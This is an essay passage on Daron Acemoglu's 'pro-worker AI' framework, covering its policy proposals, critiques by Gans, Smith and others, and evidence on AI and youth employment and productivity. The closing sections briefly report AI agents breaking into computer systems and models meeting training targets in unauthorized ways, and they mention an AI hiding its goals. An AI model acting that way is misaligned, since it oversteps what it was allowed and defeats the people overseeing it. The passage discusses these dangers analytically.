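One difficulty with steering technology is that if technology leaders are powerful enough to set its direction, they may also be powerful enough to stop anyone from checking them. Farrell notes that Amazon, accused of retaliating against workers at a unionized warehouse, argued that the federal agency enforcing labor rights was unconstitutional. Britain's history shows that workers can overcome this kind of resistance, but their success came too late for the weavers who lost their livelihoods to benefit much.

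### What counts as pro-worker AI

By September 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson were working with the MIT labor economist David Autor on what they called "pro-worker AI". The fullest account is their February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project, part of the Brookings Institution. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both direct traffic to keep people safe, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn the guards' job in a few days.

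Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five types, mostly illustrated by electrical work:

| Type | Example | Effect on workers | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | They do the same tasks faster, but lower prices may reduce their pay | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Much the same | Ambiguous |
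| Automation | A robot installs the cables | Their expertise loses value | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter lets a technician do what took several specialists | Newcomers gain, while specialists may lose | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics and occupancy sensors make wiring more complex | New expertise is needed | Yes |

They apply this to three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000. The first gives instructions that anyone could follow, so airlines would no longer pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose unusual faults, but it also lets beginners compete for work that only veterans could do before. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Only the third is unambiguously pro-worker, because there are hardly any spacecraft technicians for the newly trained mechanics to undercut.

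Requiring new work to involve scarce expertise addresses one of the problems raised in the forum, where data labeling counted as a new task even though it was often a bad job. Acemoglu and colleagues say most of the 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024 were closer to "more work" than "new work", because the skills they required were abundant or easy to learn.

The paper's five real examples are less convincing than its definitions:

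- Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but there are no data on wages.
- An AI search tool helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively call it pro-worker, since it might simply save labor.
- A tool called Empowerment Companion guides custodians with disabilities through their work orders and checks the results.
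- A classroom tool like the one in Acemoglu's 2021 essay does not exist yet, although the three economists are helping to develop it.
- A Chinese delivery app added a chatbot that turns text into speech and back, so that workers with impaired hearing could call customers.

The evidence is best for the delivery app. Before the change, workers with impaired hearing got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. Afterward they got better reviews. But the chatbot let more people do an existing task rather than creating a new one, so it seems to be expertise-leveling, a type the paper classifies as ambiguous.

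### From the book's remedies to the 2026 proposals

Power and Progress proposed stronger unions and labor laws, and subsidies for technologies that raise labor's share of income. Acemoglu and Johnson thought taxes on automation were "currently not practical" because it was too hard to separate automation from other uses of software. The 2023 memo recommended equal taxes on labor and equipment, limits on workplace surveillance, research funding and a center of AI expertise in government.

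The most distinctive of the 2026 paper's nine proposals starts with health care and education, where the government already pays many of the bills. Public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money pays for 92 percent of school spending. Governments could set goals for AI in these sectors, buy tools that meet them, and pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI support. Governments would need their own AI experts to do this well.

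The US government has changed what hospitals buy before. After Congress offered money and threatened penalties in 2009, the share of US hospitals with electronic health records went from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that the government can spread a technology, though not that it can choose one that helps workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues would also fund research on how people and AI work together, since some combinations perform worse than either alone. They suggest prize competitions so that public money doesn't protect weak projects. They would reduce the tax advantage of software over workers, enforce antitrust law, and give workers a say in how employers use AI. People whose work is used to train AI systems would get more legal control over that work. They would also loosen licensing rules so that people with better tools could do work now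 reserved for doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals.

In July 2026, Acemoglu proposed a shorter list of policies in an essay that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He kept equal taxes and added subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market where experts could sell high-quality data.

These plans have not satisfied critics on the left or the right. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defended Acemoglu against an attack in The Economist but still called the proposals too vague. The free-market think tank AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) said that millions of business decisions shape technology's effect on jobs, so a plan made in Washington could not control it.

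### Does innovation need steering?

Smith's main objection is that Acemoglu and Johnson never show that companies have a "menu of technologies" to choose from. He found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different invention for workers' sake. When American unions demanded training in the 1960s, for instance, they were helping workers adapt to machines companies had already chosen.

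Smith also thinks the book infers each technology's effects from what happened to wages. It treats the telegraph as a source of new tasks, although the telegraph also replaced messengers. Independent evidence supports the general claim that new tasks matter. Autor and other researchers found that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But this finding doesn't show which inventions created the work, so Smith's complaint about individual cases stands.

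Smith's evidence on robots is mixed. He lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that adopted robots employed more people. He presents them as contradicting Acemoglu and Restrepo, but Acemoglu and Restrepo studied local labor markets, and a company can use robots to win sales and hire more people while its rivals lay workers off. Another study on the list, by Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, challenges them more directly because it found that automation patents were followed by higher employment in local labor markets.

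The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, accepts that the direction of technology is a choice. He finds it persuasive that countries with stronger labor institutions chose differently and still had competitive companies. But he disputes the prediction of so-so automation, because adopting AI forces a company to reorganize and he expects companies to do that only where the gains are large. His argument is sensible, and AI has become much more capable since he made it. However, companies can also automate to avoid paying rents to workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo now have evidence that companies target the tasks where those rents are high.

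### Automation for one worker, help for another

Gans and his coauthors on two books about AI, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, have since raised a more basic problem. They argue that automating one person's task can augment another person's work. Satellite navigation made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable, but it also allowed many more people to drive for a living.

Acemoglu and colleagues largely concede this in their 2026 paper. They report that the US had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, as ride-hailing apps removed the need for local knowledge or a taxi medallion. Average earnings in the job fell from 67 percent to 55 percent of the national average, but there were so many more drivers that their combined pay more than doubled relative to that average. This total overstates the gain, because many of the new drivers would have earned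 something elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues still don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker.

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, sees a contradiction in their definition. A tool that expands people's abilities usually makes those abilities less scarce, and so less valuable. Education does the same. Literacy paid well when few people could read, yet nobody thinks teaching everyone to read was bad for workers.

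Suppose ten technicians earn $80,000 each and ten helpers earn $40,000. A new tool lets the helpers do the technicians' work, and everyone's pay settles at $60,000. Total pay is unchanged, but each helper gains $20,000 and each technician loses the same amount, so whether the tool is pro-worker depends on which workers are meant.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't oppose such tools. They call the effects mixed, and their licensing proposal would encourage more of these tools. But Gans is right that the value of expertise is a poor goal by itself, since a guild can raise that value by keeping people out.

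Gans also complains that none of the nine policies corrects a clear market failure. That is unfair to the tax proposal, which addresses a measured difference in how the US taxes labor and machines, and to antitrust, which has a fairly clear purpose. It is a better criticism of the other policies. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes to show that most AI investment favors automation. In their abstract for the Hamilton Project, they write that market failures "lead to" too little pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that market failures "may" do so.

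### Bargaining power and lighter work

The Economic Policy Institute, which blames weak wages on employers' power, found some support for its view in Acemoglu's own research. According to Smith, two of its economists, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens, noticed that Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study also measured investment in information technology generally, and found that it had either no effect or a positive effect on employment and wages. This is awkward for Acemoglu because AI is more like office software than a welding robot.

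Power and Progress partly agrees with the institute, since it argues that shared prosperity requires countervailing power. Bargaining power and technology are also hard to separate as causes if companies automate to avoid paying well-organized workers. CEPR, a left-leaning research group in Washington, suggested in a review of the book that the rules that make the rich richer should also be weakened.

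A 2024 article in the journal *AI & Society* objected that the book tries to preserve work when AI could lighten it. Daniel Susskind had raised a similar point in the forum. Acemoglu objects to a society without jobs, but his framework leaves room for shorter hours. Workers who become more valuable to their employers can ask for time off instead of higher pay, as the movement for the eight-hour day did. They have much less bargaining power once a company no longer needs them.

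### Could a government identify pro-worker AI before it is built?

The book's test for automation is whether a technology reduces labor's share of the income a business generates. This share is measurable, but the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a clinic generates $10 million a year and pays $6 million of it in wages. With a new AI tool, it generates $12 million and pays the same staff $6.6 million. Wages have risen 10 percent, but the test counts the tool as automation because labor's share has fallen from 60 percent to 55 percent.

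The result also becomes clear only after people have used the tool. Smith thinks officials who tried to predict it would be guessing, and notes that demand for radiologists boomed after experts expected AI to replace them. Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the TLS (2024), also thought that people could diagnose a technology's effects after it arrived but could hardly predict them.

Acemoglu and colleagues supply perhaps the best evidence for this view. They guess that Empowerment Companion, which they consider potentially pro-worker, differs little in its technology from the Flex app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss drivers. The difference is "intention rather than technology", and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. An official who inspected both programs before their release might be unable to tell them apart.

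Democratic control would not remove this uncertainty. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction and that relying too much on technocracy could be dangerous. Voters can decide what they want AI to do for workers, but they have no better way than experts to predict what an unfinished product will do.

Governments probably can't identify pro-worker AI before it is built, but they could often do so by testing it before buying it for everyone. A school district could try a teaching tool in some of its schools, then compare staffing, pay and student results with those in the rest. The three economists plan to evaluate their own classroom tool in a large Indian state, and hope to do the same in Kenya and Nigeria.

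Private employers are harder to influence this way, because they can change how they use a tool after any trial. Policies that require no judgment about particular products are more promising for them. Smith prefers industry-wide bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He adds that if inventors can foresee how their products will affect workers, a wage subsidy would reward them for making workers more valuable. Acemoglu's plan to tax labor and software equally works in much the same way, so he and Smith are closer on policy than their argument about the book suggests.

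## Has AI followed the automation and surveillance path?

Before Acemoglu wrote the 2021 essay, he, Autor and colleagues (2020) examined nearly all the job vacancies that US employers posted online from 2010 in *AI and Jobs*. Advertisements for AI specialists grew rapidly between 2010 and 2018, especially at workplaces where AI could do some of the existing work. Those workplaces also cut hiring for other jobs. But the researchers found no discernible link between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

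The lack of an effect on occupations and industries could mean that AI was replacing people in too few tasks to matter nationally, or that other employers hired the workers that companies using AI no longer wanted. In a 2021 Washington Post article, Acemoglu cited the study as evidence that companies hire less when they adopt AI. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that, without an effect on occupations and industries, there was at most "the weakest trace of a signal" that AI was causing unemployment. His reading of the data was fair, but the data ended four years before ChatGPT was released.

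### Young workers since 2022

The clearest sign of change since then is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups.

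Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

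The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers who already had such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and base pay was hardly affected.

Changes like these are easy to miss in employment totals. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Acemoglu's observation that customer service employment had barely moved in recent years. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so firms can hire far fewer of them without much effect on the total.

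Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. In a second sample it shrank from 19 points to 6, too little to distinguish from chance. Something other than AI may therefore be hurting new graduates. But AI may hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case accounting for education hides part of its effect.

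The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but they were roughly back to their earlier positions by November 2022. Rising interest rates don't explain the pattern well, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the US and the UK. But Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

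The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It reported AI-linked layoffs in finance and IT and an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but warned that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons. AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, but the 19 percent is not an estimate of the jobs it has eliminated.

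### Replacing workers or complementing them

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also tried to separate automation from complementary uses of AI. They used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automating use was most common. With other kinds of use held constant, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower where automating use was one standard deviation higher. For workers over 40, growth was slightly higher where complementary use was more common. In later Claude data, a simple comparison of occupations again linked automating use to falling youth employment, but the pattern for complementary use was mixed.

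These results support Acemoglu's view that the two uses of AI have different effects on employment. But the data describe conversations, and a conversation that automates a task may complement the person having it. If a senior programmer asks Claude to write a routine program, the programmer gets more done and the company may decide it doesn't need a junior. The same use of AI helps one worker and replaces another, as Joshua Gans and his coauthors argued about automation generally. If this were happening often, one would expect the difference between age groups that appears in the payroll data.

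The data also contain very little information about the new tasks on which Acemoglu's hopes for workers depend. According to Brookings, several prominent studies combine measures of exposure to AI with employment in existing occupations. The ADP study uses an occupational classification from 2010, so it has to count any newer kind of work under an old heading. This method can detect a decline in existing work, but it can't show whether new work is making up for it.

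Acemoglu nevertheless called AI "so far predominantly focused on automation" in *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), his slides for a World Bank talk. The payroll evidence makes that more believable than it was in 2021, but the claim is about what companies build and buy, which payroll data don't measure.

Employers' expectations about AI and employment are mixed. Banque de France (2026) reported that in euro-area manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect more employment growth. In a separate survey of about 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Both can be true, because a growing firm may buy more AI and hire more people while needing fewer workers for each sale.

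### How much AI adds to productivity

Acemoglu's forecast of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is a multiplication:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

In 2024, Acemoglu used other researchers' estimates to put the share of tasks that AI would affect over ten years at about 4.6 percent. Early studies of generative AI suggested an average cost saving of about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives an upper limit of 0.71 percent.

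He thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge, such as writing a short document. Savings should be smaller where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure, as when a doctor treats a patient with several illnesses. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu's figure in June 2026 was about 0.55 percent. He expected GDP to rise by more, 1 or 1.5 percent.

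The next month, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise his estimates. Acemoglu said the models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications businesses need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said he would raise his estimates "a little bit, but not radically".

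Under this formula, better models alone wouldn't change the forecast much. If the average saving doubled to 28.8 percent, the gain would still be only 1.3 percent. Cowen expected AI to add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth each year, as he said information technology did in the late 1990s. That would be about 5 percent over ten years. To achieve it at Acemoglu's original cost saving, AI would have to affect about 35 percent of tasks. The formula is only an approximation for large savings, but on this estimate the two economists seem to disagree mainly about how much of the economy AI will reach.

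Cowen's number is not extreme. The slides for Acemoglu's World Bank talk include an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's formula also leaves out an effect he considers important. It counts only the productivity gained by making existing work cheaper, but he told Cowen that AI will also raise productivity by making new things possible. If companies built the kind of AI he wants, his forecast would be too low.

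In Genre and Parpais's survey, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Only 31 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all firms in this group, said it had already made them more productive. These answers are managers' impressions rather than measurements of output, but they fit Acemoglu's view that businesses are slow to turn better models into better results.

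Disappointing productivity could mean that AI is so-so automation, which displaces workers while saving little, or that AI is excellent but most firms have not yet learned to use it. To find out which is true, researchers would have to find firms that had used AI to cut staff and check how much those firms saved.

Acemoglu can expect AI to raise productivity only a little and still worry about wages, because losing tasks to AI can lower wages more than cheaper production raises them. Suppose labor performs 60 percent of tasks and AI takes over 5 percentage points of them at a cost saving of 14.4 percent. In Acemoglu's simple wage formula, labor's smaller share of tasks cuts wages by about 8 percent, while cheaper production adds back less than 1 percent. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because AI would help people with many of those tasks instead of taking them over, and because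 new investment and new tasks would offset some of the loss.

### Surveillance and control

AI surveillance exists. Alexander, who rejected most of Acemoglu's Washington Post article, agreed that China was using AI to monitor the Uyghurs and called it "extremely bad". Amazon's warehouse scanners, which the forum's respondents described, are a workplace example.

Alexander replied that any general-purpose technology makes harmful activities more efficient too. Electricity powers security cameras and police databases, yet few people would say that electricity took the wrong path. The comparison is a useful check on Acemoglu's argument, but electric cameras still needed people to watch the screens, which limited how many citizens or employees anyone could follow. AI can do the watching, so that limit is disappearing.

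The essay also made the stronger claim that demand from governments and companies was steering AI toward surveillance. Acemoglu has offered much less evidence for this than for his claims about wages. His World Bank slides mention surveillance at work and in politics as a historical source of inequality, illustrated with Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a prison where an unseen guard could watch any inmate. They don't estimate how much monitoring has grown or how much AI research serves it. It is fair to conclude that AI has made surveillance easier, but harder to say that surveillance has determined what kind of AI gets developed.

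Acemoglu has been more specific about social media. He told Cowen that he wants people to be free to say whatever they like, but wants to regulate the algorithms that decide who sees it. One of his proposals is a feed that shows posts from friends and chosen outlets in chronological order. Cowen objected that the printing press had spread the ideas of Marx and Lenin, with far worse results. Acemoglu answered that societies had long since adjusted to books, but not to software that finds each person's weaknesses and exploits them. His distinction is reasonable, though it depends on how strongly these algorithms influence people, and he gave no figures for that.

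The two also disagreed about whether AI concentrates power. Cowen pointed out that many large American companies use open-source models, often from China, which some people think are only nine months behind the best proprietary ones. He thought that with so much competition, most of the gains would go to users. Acemoglu estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that the companies that build the models will fail to capture most of the profits, though he admitted he was making the number up.

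Open models would spread the profits more widely, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce surveillance, because an employer or a police force can run one without anyone's permission. Competition among AI companies therefore addresses only part of Acemoglu's concern about power.

Alexander also doubted Acemoglu's remedy, which was oversight from society and government. He asked how this would stop the Chinese surveillance state, where the government itself carries out the surveillance. This is a serious problem for Acemoglu's proposals in authoritarian countries, but in democracies courts and legislatures can still restrict what the police and employers do.

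### What changes if AI keeps improving

The essay assumed that superintelligence was not close. As of late 2026, AI models write software, carry out long tasks as agents, and help make new mathematical and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu acknowledges much of this, but told Fortune in August that the models were still unreliable at some tasks and needed "a lot of detailed babysitting".

Several of his arguments would hold even if AI became much more capable. Taxes would still favor machines over people, and employers would still automate partly to avoid paying rents to workers. Surveillance would become more effective. But his productivity forecast and his hopes for workers depend on AI having limits.

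Acemoglu told Fortune in June that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across almost all mental work. If companies built it, so-so automation would no longer be the main problem, because the machines would be far cheaper and better than the workers they replaced. The economy would grow quickly, but there might be few new tasks in which people had the advantage. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says people in the debate about AI and jobs disagree mainly about how soon AI can do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. It puts Acemoglu among "the patient", who expect AI to take longer.

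In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu argues that humans and AI are more likely to complement each other than to be substitutes, because they work differently. Humans learn from a few examples, form hypotheses and test them, while AI finds patterns in enormous amounts of data. But machines can replace people without working the way people do. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic from clerks, though they were nothing like a human mind. Whether people keep an advantage depends on which tasks they can do better or more cheaply than AI, and that can change as AI improves.

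Acemoglu also thinks AGI is the wrong goal. MIT Sloan quotes him calling it "the enemy of pro-worker AI", and he told Cowen that pursuing it through large language models was "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources". He would prefer more models built for particular fields and trained on high-quality data. He says such models are more common in China than in the US. An electrician might well get more from one of them than from a chatbot. But the advances in coding and mathematics that Acemoglu praises came from frontier models, so it isn't obvious that specialized models would have produced more.

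Acemoglu's views on dangerous AI have changed more. In the Washington Post article, he urged readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence and recognize the harm AI was already doing. Alexander replied that present harms don't rule out later ones, just as hurricanes today don't rule out famines from climate change by 2100. He added that work on current systems could help with later ones. For example, learning how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might help researchers find out whether a much more capable AI was hiding its goals.

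In September 2026, Acemoglu wrote about AI agents that had broken into computer systems. Gans quotes him arguing that the agents showed "distorted intelligence" rather than progress toward superintelligence. Acemoglu says developers train models to meet targets that can't fully specify what people want, and the models meet them in ways nobody authorized. Gans replied that AI could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally feared. He is right that the two are compatible, since a system can pursue a badly chosen goal very competently. Acemoglu still doubts that superintelligence is near, but he now takes seriously a danger close to the one Alexander accused him of dismissing.

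Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as confining AI to safe uses and treating it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans thinks this would have prevented most of today's uses of AI and left experimentation to a few organizations. Such limits could also hold back pro-worker AI, because workers and employers often have to try a tool before they know what new work it makes possible.
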